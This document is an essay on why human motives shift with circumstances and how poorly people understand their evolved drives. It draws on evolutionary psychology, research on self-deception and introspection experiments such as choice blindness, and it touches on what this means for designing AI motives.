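# Why human motives change with circumstances, and how well people understand their own evolved drives

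## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Human motives vary with circumstances. A person wants different things when hungry and when fed, or when frightened and when safe, and those wants may shift again when the person gains money, authority or new companions. Biologists and psychologists have long studied these shifts. More recently, some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have taken an interest in them because they hope to derive the motives of future machines from human ones.

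A woman who has drunk coffee every morning for ten years may find, a few weeks into a pregnancy, that the smell turns her stomach, as does the smell of the onions she used to enjoy. Nobody has told her to avoid either, and some months later she likes both again. If a friend asks why she stopped drinking coffee, she can truthfully say that it smelled disgusting, but that explains very little about why her reaction changed.

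The psychologist Leda Cosmides and the anthropologist John Tooby helped found evolutionary psychology, the study of the mind as a product of natural selection. *Beyond intuition and instinct blindness* (Cosmides and Tooby, 1994) explains pregnant women's food aversions with a hypothesis from Margie Profet. All plant foods contain toxins, and some that an adult's liver clears easily can harm an embryo. Profet proposed that the threshold at which food becomes repellent drops while the embryo is most at risk, and rises again when the mother's need for calories matters more.

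A broader claim about human motives generalises from cases like this one. It has three parts:

1. Human drives respond to conditions. A drive is an evolved mechanism that makes some states or events rewarding or aversive, such as hunger or the wish for approval.
2. Natural selection gave people little reason to understand their drives, since a drive can do its work in a person who has no idea how it operates (and some theorists add that understanding it could even have been a handicap).
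3. People's intuitions about motives are therefore unreliable guides, both for psychologists and for engineers who rely on those intuitions when they design an AI.

The "therefore" in the claim is a substantial inference, because drives could change with circumstances while people understood them perfectly well. A person could also be ignorant of how a drive works yet know exactly what it makes her want. Whether the conclusion follows depends on whether the argument shows that people don't know how their drives work or that they don't know what their drives make them want.

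A motive, as distinct from a drive, is what moves a person to a particular act, whether or not she can report it. The woman's motive for leaving the kitchen is to get away from a smell, and the drive behind it is the mechanism that makes some smells repellent. Her motive is condition-dependent, meaning that its strength or direction varies with her bodily state or surroundings.

### Why a drive exists and how it works

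Biologists have two kinds of explanation for why the woman avoids coffee. An ultimate explanation is about why natural selection favoured a trait. In this case, women whose aversions sharpened in early pregnancy lost fewer embryos to toxins and left more descendants. A proximate explanation is about how the trait works in the living individual, through hormones, brain circuits, learning and feelings. The woman smells the coffee, her threshold for disgust is low, and she feels sick and leaves. Both explanations can be true at once. Saying that she "really" avoids coffee to protect the embryo, and not because it disgusts her, confuses an ultimate explanation with a motive.

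The woman could hardly have worked out the ultimate explanation for herself. As Cosmides and Tooby point out, women take in thousands of plant toxins a day, embryos miscarry for many reasons, and early miscarriages often go unnoticed. No one could connect a particular food to a lost pregnancy from one lifetime's experience. The aversions spread without anyone needing to understand the connection, because over thousands of generations the women with more protective aversions had more surviving children.

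Profet's account is still a hypothesis, though, and Cosmides and Tooby write about it more confidently than their own standards allow. They require anyone who calls a trait an adaptation to show that it is especially well suited to solving a problem that recurred over the history of the species, and that it is not better explained as a by-product. Pregnancy sickness could in principle be a side effect of hormonal changes that serve another purpose. In that case, the distinction between ultimate and proximate explanation would still apply, because the proximate explanation for the woman's disgust would stay the same and only the ultimate one would change.

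Circumstances alone never explain a motive. *Evolutionary Psychology* (Cosmides and Tooby, 1993) gives the example of dung, which repels people but attracts dung flies, who mate around it and lay their eggs in it. Because the two species respond in opposite ways to the same stimulus, the cause must lie partly in their nervous systems. Ancestors who found dung appetising would have fallen ill more often and left fewer children, and people today descend from the ones who kept away. Similarly, pregnancy, hunger or danger can change what a person wants only because she has mechanisms that respond to these conditions.

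### Carrying out adaptations without aiming at reproduction

Selection favours whatever increases reproduction, but it has not produced people who want above all to reproduce. Evolutionary psychologists describe organisms as adaptation-executers, meaning that organisms carry out the behaviour their evolved mechanisms produce and do not aim at the reproductive success that explains why they have those mechanisms.

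The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* explains the reasoning. Biologists measure evolutionary success by inclusive fitness, roughly the number of copies of its genes that an organism passes on, including those it passes on by helping relatives. Nobody had an explicit concept of inclusive fitness before the twentieth century, but animals had been learning by reward and punishment for millions of years. No animal could foresee that eating fat in autumn would help it to breed in spring, but selection could favour brains in which eating fat felt good. Such a reward comes soon after the behaviour, long before any effect on reproduction. An apple tastes sweet when the animal eats it, so the animal only has to learn how to get more apples. When human ancestors became able to plan, they used that ability to pursue the things they already found rewarding.

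Yudkowsky grants that a creature could in principle reason out everything it does from a single wish to reproduce. It would eat because it believed it needed food to have offspring, and it would give up sweets once it learned that they had become harmful. Natural selection produced no such creature because it works by small changes to existing designs and cannot redesign a nervous system from scratch.

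The gap between what people find rewarding and what helps them reproduce is clearest where surroundings have changed. Couples who use contraception still enjoy sex, and people eat sugar that does them no good. According to Cosmides and Tooby, the time since farming began is less than one per cent of the past two million years, too short for people to have evolved complex new adaptations even to agriculture, let alone to industrial society. Some people want children very much, but that desire is itself one more motive, and those who have it seldom calculate how many copies of their genes will result.

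A person can act on a drive successfully for a lifetime without any idea of what it evolved to do. This is the strongest support for the idea that natural selection gave people little reason to understand their drives. It concerns only what the drives are for, and leaves open how well people know what they want.

### Instinct blindness

The observation that people overlook their own instincts is older than evolutionary psychology. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), William James asked why people smile rather than scowl when pleased, and why they cannot talk to a crowd as they talk to a single friend. He thought only a philosopher would find such questions worth asking, while an ordinary person would reply that *of course* we smile. James supposed that other animals also take their instincts for granted, and that a broody hen would find it monstrous if any creature was not fascinated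 by a nestful of eggs.

People fail to notice that ordinary wants and inferences need explaining, because the mechanisms behind them work without effort. Cosmides and Tooby named this instinct blindness. In a later chapter, *The Modular Nature of Human Intelligence*, they observe that people ask why someone refuses to eat but hardly ever why anyone eats.

Lack of effort is one cause. Another is that a well-made mechanism never produces the alternative thoughts that would reveal how it works. Cosmides and Tooby give the example that we should help a man because he is the victim of bad luck, but need not help him if he idles and lives off others. Both ideas seem too obvious to discuss. Swapping the conclusions, so that the idler deserves help and the unlucky man does not, sounds bizarre but involves no logical contradiction. Because people do not spontaneously think the reversed thoughts, they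 never notice that something rules them out, and they mistake a feature of their own minds for a feature of the world.

There is experimental evidence that a problem can feel easy or hard because the mind's machinery handles some kinds of problem better than others. In the Wason selection task, subjects check whether anyone has broken an "if–then" rule. When the rule is that all people born under Leo are brave, fewer than one subject in ten sees that the people to check are the Leos and the cowards. When the rule is a bargain, such as that anyone who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on his face, 70 to 90 per cent correctly check the people eating cassava and the people without tattoos. Cosmides and Tooby infer that people have evolved circuits for detecting cheats. Others have proposed that people reason well about permissions of every kind, but Cosmides and Tooby believe that their experiments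 rule this out. The dispute matters little for self-knowledge, because the two problems have the same logical form and subjects can't tell from solving them why one is so much easier.

Cosmides and Tooby conclude from this that intuition about the mind is "systematically misleading", which is a stronger claim than that it is unreliable. But they are criticizing researchers who use intuition to decide which mechanisms to look for. They did not test whether ordinary people misreport what they want, and their argument doesn't require that people do. James's common man knows he loves the maiden but doesn't see that his love needs explaining.

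In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) applies the same kind of argument to engineering. He compares innate human drives to a reward function, the rule that scores outcomes for a learning system and so shapes what it comes to pursue. He suggests that one such drive rewards people when others think well of them, or when they imagine that others do, and that it is so constant in most lives that people can barely picture a mind without it. In his view, this leads people to expect any intelligent machine to be naturally helpful and deferential, although a machine that learns from rewards would lack the drive unless programmers wrote it in. The example depends on this drive existing, which is Byrnes's own proposal about the brain.

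Byrnes (2026), in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, takes human social drives as a starting point rather than concluding that engineers should ignore human nature. He warns against copying these drives slavishly, and tentatively favours an AI modelled on a certain kind of stubborn human truth-seeker. One argument in favour of intuition, from *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, is that the less human an AI's motives are, the harder people will find it to predict what the AI will do in a new situation. People may understand human motives poorly, but they may understand any other kind even less.

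### Three reasons why behaviour changes

An observer who knows only that the woman has stopped buying coffee can't tell why. Her drive may be in a different state because her threshold for disgust has moved, so a smell she used to like now repels her. Or she may have learned something, perhaps that her doctor advises against caffeine, and given up a drink she would still enjoy. Or the café may have doubled its prices, in which case she may want coffee as much as before and have learned nothing new about it except its price.

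Only a change in a drive's state shows that the drive has responded to conditions. Learning can give a person a new motive without changing the underlying drive. For example, a woman who comes to believe that coffee threatens her child's health may now want to avoid it, but her desire for a healthy child is the same as before. Changes in options and prices may alter behaviour without changing even the motive. A large change in behaviour is therefore weak evidence that what someone wants has changed.

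Observers can often tell the three causes apart by watching what happens when the old conditions return. If the price stopped her from buying coffee, she buys it again as soon as the price falls. If her drive was in a different state, her taste for coffee returns when her body returns to its former state, without her learning anything new. If she stopped because of something she learned, the change tends to last until she learns otherwise. The test is imperfect because the causes mix. A pregnant woman who is repeatedly sick after eating onions may learn to dislike them, and the dislike can outlast the pregnancy.

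### Four things a person might know

"Do people understand their own motives?" combines several questions, and a person can do well on one and badly on another. Psychologists call it introspection when she answers by examining her own thoughts and feelings and reporting what she finds. In the pregnancy case, there are four separate things she might know, and each is checked in a different way.

| What she might know | In the pregnancy case | How an observer could check |
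|---|---|---|
| What I want now | Coffee repels me | See whether her choices fit what she reports |
| What moved me to act | I left the kitchen because of the smell, not the heat | Remove the smell, leave the heat, and see whether she stays |
| What I would want in other conditions | Before the pregnancy: I will go off coffee | Compare her forecast with what she later wants |
| Why the drive exists | Such aversions protected embryos, if Profet is right | Compare rival accounts of what the aversion is suited to do |

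People can be ignorant of why a drive exists and still know that they have it, that it caused something they did, and that it will return. Everyone who lived before Darwin lacked the ultimate, or evolutionary, explanation of hunger, but they knew when they were hungry. Many also knew that they had stolen bread because of hunger, and stored food because they expected to be hungry again in winter. In an interview in The Nature-Nurture-Nietzsche Newsletter, a defender of evolutionary explanations concedes that a therapist can practise cognitive-behaviour therapy, which works on a patient's present habits of thought and action, without understanding the ultimate origins of our vulnerability to distress.

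Instinct blindness is good evidence that people don't know why their drives exist or how much machinery lies behind them. Separate evidence is needed to show that they are also wrong about their present wants, about the causes of their acts, or about what they would want in other conditions. Knowing why a drive exists also doesn't automatically help people predict their own wants. A biologist who accepts Profet's account of pregnancy sickness may still stock up on coffee in the first week of her own pregnancy, without foreseeing that by the sixth she will be unable to open the cupboard where she keeps it.

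## Why evolution might leave people ignorant of their own motives

Evolution might have left people ignorant of their own motives for any of three reasons. Understanding one's own drives may have brought no benefit, so selection never favoured it. It may have been harmful, because people who know their selfish motives lie about them less convincingly. Or genes may have been unable to produce it. Each reason would lead to a different kind of ignorance, so evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others.

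### Insight had no use

A pregnant woman disgusted by the smell of coffee wouldn't leave the kitchen any sooner if she also knew that toxins can harm an embryo, so a mutation that gave her this knowledge would have given no advantage that helped it spread.

Instinct blindness also hides how complicated our mental machinery is. Cosmides and Tooby repeat a legend that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky once assigned machine vision to a graduate student as a summer project. Because people see without effort, researchers took years to discover how hard the problem is.

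They also argue that a mechanism could work better if its owner can't consider the alternatives it rules out. The sentences a child hears are compatible with infinitely many grammars. A child could in principle guess that English forms a plural by spelling the word backwards, but no child does, and a child who considered every such rule would never learn to speak. The mechanism for learning language works by keeping the child from considering most of the possibilities.

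But if insight into their own motives had no evolutionary use, it follows only that people are not born with it. People learn many things that selection never favoured, such as calculus, with abilities that evolved for other purposes. They could learn about their drives in the same way, by remembering what they did and felt.

The argument also doesn't explain why people's mistakes about their motives should be flattering. If evolution had merely left people uninformed, they would have no particular reason to think themselves kinder than they are.

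### Insight did harm

Robert Trivers, an evolutionary biologist, proposed in the 1970s that people deceive themselves so that they can deceive others better. Self-deception here means holding a favourable false belief about oneself or one's motives because the belief is useful. *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) gives the fullest account of the theory. A liar may look nervous or visibly control himself, and he has to keep both the truth and his story in mind. Trivers regards the signs of this mental effort as the most important clue to lying when strangers meet. Someone who believes his own story doesn't show these signs and has less to keep track of. If others discover that the story is false, they may also punish him less than they would punish a liar.

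The theory applies to motives as well as facts. A revolutionary who believes he wants power only for the people's sake may win more followers than one who knows he wants it for himself.

Von Hippel and Trivers explain how one person can be both the deceiver and the deceived by pointing to divisions within the mind, such as those between conscious and unconscious memories and between automatic and controlled thinking. A man might consciously believe that he reported a colleague's mistake out of duty, while an unconscious memory of wanting the colleague's job influenced what he did.

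There is some evidence that people's bodies reveal when they are lying. PsyPost's *Your body exhibits subtle physiological changes when you engage in self deception*, a news report on a laboratory study, explains that telling a clear lie usually makes people sweat more. People who boasted when they were unsure of the facts showed less stress than outright liars. This fits Trivers's theory, although being unsure of the truth is different from believing something false.

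### When self-deception would pay

False beliefs also harm the people who hold them. A man who overrates his strength may frighten off some rivals, but he will also start fights that he loses. A simple calculation shows when the advantage of sincerity outweighs this harm.

Suppose someone makes a false claim that brings a benefit *b* if listeners accept it and a penalty *k* if they catch him. Listeners catch a knowing liar with probability *d*, and a sincere believer with a lower probability *s*. The sincere believer also pays a cost *c*, because he acts on his false belief in other situations. On average, each of them gains:

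- Knowing liar: (1 − *d*)*b* − *dk* = *b* − *d*(*b* + *k*)
- Sincere believer: (1 − *s*)*b* − *sk* − *c* = *b* − *s*(*b* + *k*) − *c*

Subtracting the liar's gain from the believer's shows that self-deception pays better than lying when

(*d* − *s*)(*b* + *k*) > *c*

The left side is the reduction in the risk of being caught, multiplied by *b* + *k*, because a person who is caught loses the benefit *b* and suffers the penalty *k*.

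Suppose the benefit of being believed is 10, the penalty for being caught is 20, and holding the false belief causes a loss of 4. If the liar is caught 30 per cent of the time and the sincere believer 10 per cent, the left side is 0.2 × 30 = 6. This is more than 4, so self-deception is the better strategy. The liar gains 1 on average and the believer gains 3. If listeners caught the liar only 20 per cent of the time, the left side would fall to 3. The liar would then gain 4 on average, and it would be better to know the truth and lie.

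The condition compares self-deception only with lying, but a person can also tell the truth, which in this model brings a gain of zero. If the penalty rises from 20 to 100, the left side of the condition grows to 22 and self-deception easily beats lying. But the believer now loses 5 on average and the liar loses 23, so honesty is best. Severe punishment therefore favours self-deception only if sincere believers are rarely caught. Self-deception also becomes more attractive if listeners punish sincere believers more lightly than liars, as von Hippel and Trivers suggest. With a penalty of 10 for the believer and 20 for the liar, the believer's gain in the original example rises from 3 to 4.

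The model also treats the value of sounding sincere as fixed. In *Protesting too much*, McKay, Mijovic-Prelec and Prelec (2011) object that von Hippel and Trivers ignore the moral costs of deception and the question of credibility. If everyone knows that people sincerely believe flattering things about themselves, sincerity is poor evidence that a flattering claim is true, and listeners should discount it. McKay and colleagues propose that self-deceivers are often signalling to themselves. A man who keeps repeating that he has forgiven his brother, for example, would be giving himself evidence that he is a forgiving person. This would explain why such statements can sound like a ritual and why the people who make them often don't quite believe them. A half-believed claim would also bring less of the advantage that Trivers's theory requires, because the speaker still has something to hide.

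### Testing whether people believe what it pays to believe

Trivers's theory predicts that people will become more confident in a claim when they expect to gain by persuading someone of it, and that this confidence will make them more persuasive. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, tested both predictions on 288 people in Munich. The participants took a 15-question intelligence test in groups of four. Half of them, the contestants, then learned that they could earn €15 by convincing "employers" in short face-to-face interviews that they had done well. The control group heard nothing about the interviews. Before the interviews, everyone privately estimated the chance that they were in the top two of their group. Answering truthfully gave them the best chance of a prize.

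Contestants put their chance of being in the top two at 62.0 per cent on average, and the control group at 57.8 per cent. Since exactly half of each group must be in the top two, an accurate average would be 50 per cent. The difference of 4.2 points between the groups was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049), and it lost significance when the researchers left out one very pessimistic participant. They repeated the experiment with 400 people and found a clearer difference, 60.8 against 54.4 per cent (p = 0.006).

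To test whether confidence persuades, the researchers varied it at random. Each contestant saw a coloured ball that had a three-in-four chance of correctly indicating how well they had performed. Some contestants received false good news and others false bad news, so people who had done equally well went into their interviews with different levels of confidence. In the interview, contestants said one sentence stating their chance of being in the top two, and employers, who were paid for accuracy, then estimated that chance themselves. Each extra percentage point of private confidence raised an employer's estimate by about 0.32 percentage points. Most of this effect remained after the researchers controlled for the number the contestant had stated, so employers were apparently responding to the contestant's manner as well.

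Both predictions held, but the effects were small. If 0.32 is the right figure, the extra confidence that contestants gained from expecting an interview would raise an employer's estimate by only one or two points. The control group had no interview to prepare for but was still overconfident, by about two-thirds as much as the contestants in the original experiment and two-fifths as much in the repeat. Something other than the immediate prospect of persuading someone must account for that much overconfidence.

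Other experiments suggest how people come to believe what suits them. Scientific American's *Living a Lie* describes one in which researchers paid people to persuade others about a man named Mark. The participants processed the information about him in a biased way and convinced themselves before they convinced anyone else. Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) found that people overestimated their own test performance more when they expected to persuade others of it. When they could find out how they had done, they searched in a way that tended to produce good news.

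Debating competitions allow a test outside the laboratory, because the organisers decide at random which side each team will argue. In *Self-Persuasion* (2022), Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international tournaments. They asked the debaters how likely certain factual statements were to be true, and paid them for accuracy. For a motion regretting free movement within the European Union, one statement was that over 35 per cent of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area (the European zone without internal border checks) had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK.

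Before the debaters knew their sides, the two groups held the same beliefs on average. After 15 minutes of preparation, each side was more inclined to believe facts that helped its own case, and the gap between them was about 7 percentage points. After an hour of hearing the other side's arguments, the gap was still about 5 points. Debaters also grew more confident that teams arguing their side in other rooms would win, by about 6 points before the debate and 8 points after it. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 did not noticeably reduce the bias about facts. However, the effects were about a fifth as large as the average in comparable laboratory studies.

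The bias was well known among debaters. When Schwardmann and colleagues asked expert adjudicators to forecast the debaters' answers, the adjudicators expected them to favour their own side. More experienced and successful debaters were less biased about facts, but their confidence that their side would win was just as biased. Evidently, knowing about this kind of self-deception doesn't prevent it.

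Self-deception for the sake of persuasion is only one possible cause of the debaters' bias. Debaters spend their preparation time collecting arguments for one side, and they may fail to allow for how one-sided their collection is, a mistake they could make even without an audience. Schwardmann and colleagues found that this failure explains part of the bias. They also found that debaters whose beliefs happened to suit their assigned side received higher scores, as Trivers's theory predicts. One-sided preparation is a less likely explanation for the Munich result, because the contestants had no case to prepare and gave their estimates soon after learning about the interviews.

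These experiments measured beliefs about test scores, about Mark and about public affairs, not people's beliefs about their own motives. The debating study came closest, by letting debaters divide up to €10 between a neutral charity and one connected with the motion. Before the debate, the side they had to argue made no clear difference to their gifts. So there is good evidence that people shift their beliefs when they have something to gain by persuading others, but no direct evidence here that they shift their beliefs about why they act.

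### Insight is hard to build

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner came to a similar subject through engineering. Suppose programmers want to train a neural network to value trees. The network will form some internal representation of trees as it learns, but nobody knows beforehand where that representation will be or how the network will encode it, so the programmers can't write code that finds it and rewards the network for acting on it.

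Turner argues that genes have the same limitation. A baby has no concept of death. The child learns it later, and genes don't determine which brain cells will encode it, so they can't specify a circuit that fires when, and only when, a person is thinking about death. He thinks the same is true of thoughts about seeking power, cheating on a partner or meeting someone of higher status. Genes can specify circuits that connect to cells in predictable places, such as those carrying signals from the eye, so people might have an inborn detector for cute faces. Turner's picture of the brain draws heavily on Steven Byrnes's account of innate drives. He concludes that the inborn part of human motivation is fairly simple and that learning builds the rest.

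Genes could get around this problem if a concept formed in roughly the same place in everybody's brain. Turner replies that the brains of people born blind are organised very differently. A circuit wired to the usual location of the concept of a person would miss it in them, yet they care about others too. At different times, he has put the chance that genes have access to such thoughts at between 3 and 8 per cent.

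His argument is about motives, but it can be extended to self-knowledge. For a woman to be born knowing she craves approval, her genes would have to link the mechanism that makes approval rewarding to a concept of approval she hasn't yet formed. If genes can't do this, she has to discover the craving by noticing how she behaves and feels.

An evolutionary psychologist has objected that genes act by changing how a brain develops, so they never need to find anything in a finished one. A genetic variant slightly changes the development of a body or brain, and it spreads if the change is useful. Nobody can say exactly how genes produce a hand or a retina, yet nobody doubts that they do, so our inability to imagine how genes could produce a fear of death doesn't prove that they don't. Behaviour genetics, the study of how genetic differences contribute to differences in behaviour, also provides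 evidence. In twin studies, identical twins resemble each other more than fraternal twins do in many of their values and attitudes, so genes must affect values somehow.

Turner accepts that selection has shaped people to avoid death, and disagrees only about how the fear of death develops. Twin studies can't settle this. Genes that made people easily frightened would make them more afraid of death once they learned about it, so the fear would be partly heritable even if no gene specified a circuit for thoughts of death. Cosmides and Tooby, who believe in far more inborn machinery than Turner does, also reject high heritability as evidence that a trait is an adaptation.

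A better objection is that genes can connect a drive to a learned concept indirectly. A gosling becomes attached to a large moving thing it sees soon after hatching. Its inborn detector is crude, but the moving thing is nearly always its mother, and the gosling then learns what she looks like in detail. Genes can also use signals from inside the body. Animals regulated their need for food long before they had large brains, and hunger gives a learning brain a clear signal to learn from. If this is right, people should understand a drive with a strong bodily signal, like hunger, better than one without, like the wish for approval.

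The argument also leaves open how much people learn about their motives from experience. A child can discover that she is bad-tempered when hungry, even if no gene could have encoded that fact. Turner's argument therefore gives much stronger grounds for expecting ignorance in the young and inexperienced than in adults.

### Why some self-knowledge should have paid

Knowing what one will want is useful for planning and self-control. A man who knows that he turns violent in quarrels can leave his spear at home when he goes to settle one. A woman who knows that she will eat her whole store of nuts if it is beside her bed can put it somewhere hard to reach. Both need to predict their own behaviour reasonably well, but they don't need to know why the drive exists. Ancestors who made good predictions of this sort should have done better than those who didn't, so the claim that insight had no use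 is unconvincing for this kind of self-knowledge.

Understanding oneself might also help in understanding others. The British psychologist Nicholas Humphrey developed his ideas after observing mountain gorillas in Rwanda for three months in 1972 and doing further fieldwork in Kenya, according to *I've Been Told I'm Serving The Devil*, a Korn Ferry interview with him. He came to believe that large brains evolved to deal with the demands of social life, and he told the magazine New Philosopher that human minds are for understanding other people's minds. He also came to believe that people use introspection to work out what others are thinking. Someone who has felt jealous, for example, can use that memory to predict what a jealous neighbour will do.

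If Humphrey is right, introspection must be fairly accurate, since a person with a distorted view of her own jealousy would misjudge her neighbour's. Self-deception would then have another drawback, because someone who believes his own boasts may be too ready to believe other people's. But introspection would need to be accurate only about motives people share, and only in enough detail to predict behaviour. Humphrey's theory gives no reason to expect insight into how a drive works or why it evolved.

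The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that people first evolved the ability to read other minds, and that they know their own thoughts and motives by turning the same ability on themselves. In his view, when a woman asks herself why she left a party early, she interprets the evidence much as a friend would, though she has more of it, including her feelings, mental images and silent speech. She doesn't notice that she is interpreting, so her answer feels like something she has observed.

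Under Carruthers's theory, people can be right about their motives most of the time because their evidence is usually good. The theory predicts that when the evidence is misleading, they will be confidently wrong and make mistakes similar to an observer's. It can explain these mistakes without assuming that self-deception is beneficial.

### Telling the accounts apart

The five accounts disagree most clearly about where people's mistakes should occur.

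| Account | Where people should be wrong | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Insight had no use | About what their drives are for | People who know this without learning any biology |
| Insight did harm (von Hippel and Trivers) | Where a flattering mistake helps them persuade others | Mistakes just as large when they flatter nobody and there is no one to persuade |
| Insight is hard to build (Turner's argument, extended) | About drives they have little experience of | Young children who understand a drive before they have felt it at work |
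| Introspection is for reading others (Humphrey) | About motives that few other people share | People who read a motive in others no better for having felt it themselves |
| Self-knowledge is mind-reading turned inward (Carruthers) | Wherever the evidence would mislead an observer too | People who identify their real motive when all the available evidence points to another |

Trivers's theory is the easiest to adjust to fit an unwelcome result. Nobody knows what the benefits, penalties and detection rates were for human ancestors, so a defender can choose values for the model after seeing the data. If the Munich contestants had become less confident, he could have said that boasting annoys people and modesty persuades them. He can also explain the control group's overconfidence by saying that people are always preparing to impress someone.

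Researchers can guard against this by changing one of the quantities and predicting the result beforehand. In the model, self-deception is more worthwhile when the detection rates for liars and sincere believers differ more, so confidence should matter more in front of listeners who are good at spotting lies. Schwardmann and van der Weele tested this by giving some employers a three-minute lesson in lie detection. Those employers did not respond to the contestants' private confidence at all, but the random assignment of good and bad news had gone wrong in these sessions, so the researchers could conclude little from the result. The contestants also didn't know about the lesson, so it could not have shown whether people deceive themselves more when they expect listeners who are good at spotting lies.

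Even a clear success would not settle whether self-deception evolved for persuasion. A person might learn from years of job interviews and arguments that confidence works, and become confident out of habit. Cosmides and Tooby require an adaptation to be typical of the species and develop reliably in ordinary conditions. The participants in Munich were mostly in their twenties, and the debaters were mainly current or former students who had practised arguing for years. To meet that standard, researchers would need to find the same effect in children and in societies with very different habits of boasting and modesty.

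The stories are even harder to refute in combination, because someone who accepts all of them can attribute accurate self-knowledge to planning, flattering mistakes to persuasion, and all other mistakes to the uselessness of insight. A fairer test is to look at mistakes that bring no advantage. If a shopper in an empty store picks one of several identical pairs of socks and gives a false reason for her choice, she has no one to impress and nothing to hide. Trivers's theory gives no reason to expect her mistake, while Carruthers's does.

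## Explaining one's own everyday choices

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment similar to the case of the shopper and the identical socks. Interviewers asked 52 passers-by in a shop to compare four pairs of nylon stockings and say which was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked to explain their choice, and nearly everybody denied that it might have mattered when asked directly, usually with a worried look at the interviewer.

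Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, psychologists at the University of Michigan, found this effect by accident while trying and failing to manipulate the smell of clothes on display. They guessed that shoppers habitually look at everything before choosing, and so favour what they see last.

All four pairs of stockings had the same weave, so a shopper who says she chose one pair for its finer weave is mistaken about the stockings. It is harder to say whether she is also mistaken about why she chose them.

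### Guessing at causes

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that a person knows what she feels, what she is attending to and what she intends better than any onlooker does. But they argued that she can't observe how one thing leads to another in her mind. When someone asks why she did something, she works out what would plausibly have caused it and reports that. For example, a man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may only have asked himself why people generally enjoy parties, and then checked that his worst enemies weren't there.

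If this is right, people should overlook influences that sound implausible and report plausible ones that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson found both mistakes. They had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and then do tasks such as naming a detergent. Learning the pairs doubled the average frequency of the expected answers, such as Tide for the detergent, from 10 to 20 per cent. Students explained that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mothers used it. They almost never mentioned the word pairs, though nearly all of them could still recall the pairs. In another study, a power saw ran in the hall while students watched a documentary. The noise had no detectable effect on how they rated the film, but 55 per cent said it had lowered at least one of their ratings.

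Nisbett and his colleague Nancy Bellows also compared participants with people who had not taken part. They gave women a long file on an applicant for a counselling job in a crisis centre, and varied five things: whether the file described the applicant as attractive, whether it gave her superb academic credentials, whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, whether she had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities, then reported how much each of the five things had influenced each rating. The researchers worked out the real effects by comparing readers who had seen different versions. A separate group of observers never saw a file and guessed how such things would influence them.

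The table gives the results as correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relation, and a negative number means the two variables tend to go in opposite directions.

| Rating | Readers' reports and real effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers knew what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but the observers did just as well by guessing. On the other three ratings, the readers' reports bore little relation to the real effects, and the readers made much the same mistakes as the observers. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were relying on shared beliefs about what makes a person seem intelligent or likeable.

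People may also fail to notice that their attitudes have changed. Nisbett and Wilson describe a study in which Goethals and Reckman recorded high-school students' opinions on busing, the policy of transporting children between schools to integrate them racially. A week or two later, the students met in discussion groups, where a student working for the researchers argued persistently against whatever view the rest of the group held. He turned most of the supporters of busing into opponents. The researchers then asked the students to recall their original opinions and warned them that their answers would be checked. On average, the former supporters remembered having opposed busing from the start. Someone whose wants had changed with their circumstances might likewise believe that they had always wanted the same things.

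### Explaining a choice nobody made

The stocking experiment showed that position influenced shoppers as a group, but it couldn't identify which shoppers were influenced. With four identical pairs, about a quarter of the shoppers would have picked the right-hand pair even if position made no difference, and those shoppers could truthfully deny that it had swayed them. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a card trick used to catch individuals giving false reasons. The experimenter showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. He then slid the chosen photograph across the table and, on some trials, asked the participant to explain the choice. On three of the 15 trials, he used a hidden second card to hand over the face the participant had rejected.

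Participants noticed the swap at once on only 46 of 354 trials, or 13 per cent. Swaps they reported later, in an interview, raised the total to no more than 26 per cent. They were no better at catching swaps between very different faces than between similar ones. The researchers named the effect choice blindness.

Most participants explained a choice they had not made. Some gave reasons that fit only the face they had not chosen. One man, for example, had picked a blonde woman but said he chose her for her dark hair. Others gave reasons that fit only the face they had chosen, such as that the woman was smiling, while holding a picture of a solemn one. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap judged those explanations to be as confident, detailed and emotional as the ordinary ones.

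Petter Johansson, who led the research, told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had confirmed the effect was real, which suggests that participants had not simply noticed the swaps and been too embarrassed to mention them. The team later repeated the trick with jam and tea, switching the containers before people tasted or smelled their choice again. People detected no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even between flavours as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

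*How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Hall, Johansson and colleagues, 2006) presented choice blindness as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which many researchers cited but none was extending. The method solves the problem of the individual shopper, whose explanation for a choice might happen to be true. If a man chooses a photo of a blonde, is secretly handed the photo he rejected, and praises that woman's dark hair, he is certainly not reporting why he chose the blonde.

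It is less clear what the trick reveals about ordinary explanations. A participant who trusts the experimenter has no reason to doubt that she is holding the photograph she chose, so when he asks why she chose it, she naturally looks for something attractive in it. Participants explained their real choices in much the same way as the switched ones, but this similarity doesn't show that people usually invent the reasons for their real choices too, a radical interpretation that Johansson and colleagues mention. Listeners evidently can't recognise an invented reason by how it sounds, and the people who invent one often don't realise they are doing it. The trick doesn't show how often this happens when nobody has switched the photographs.

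### What critics dispute

The shoppers may have answered a different question from the one the psychologists had in mind. The interviewers asked them which stockings were best and why, and that sounds like a question about stockings. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a reappraisal of the experiment, argues that people who cite it to discredit introspection have misidentified what the shoppers were introspecting about.

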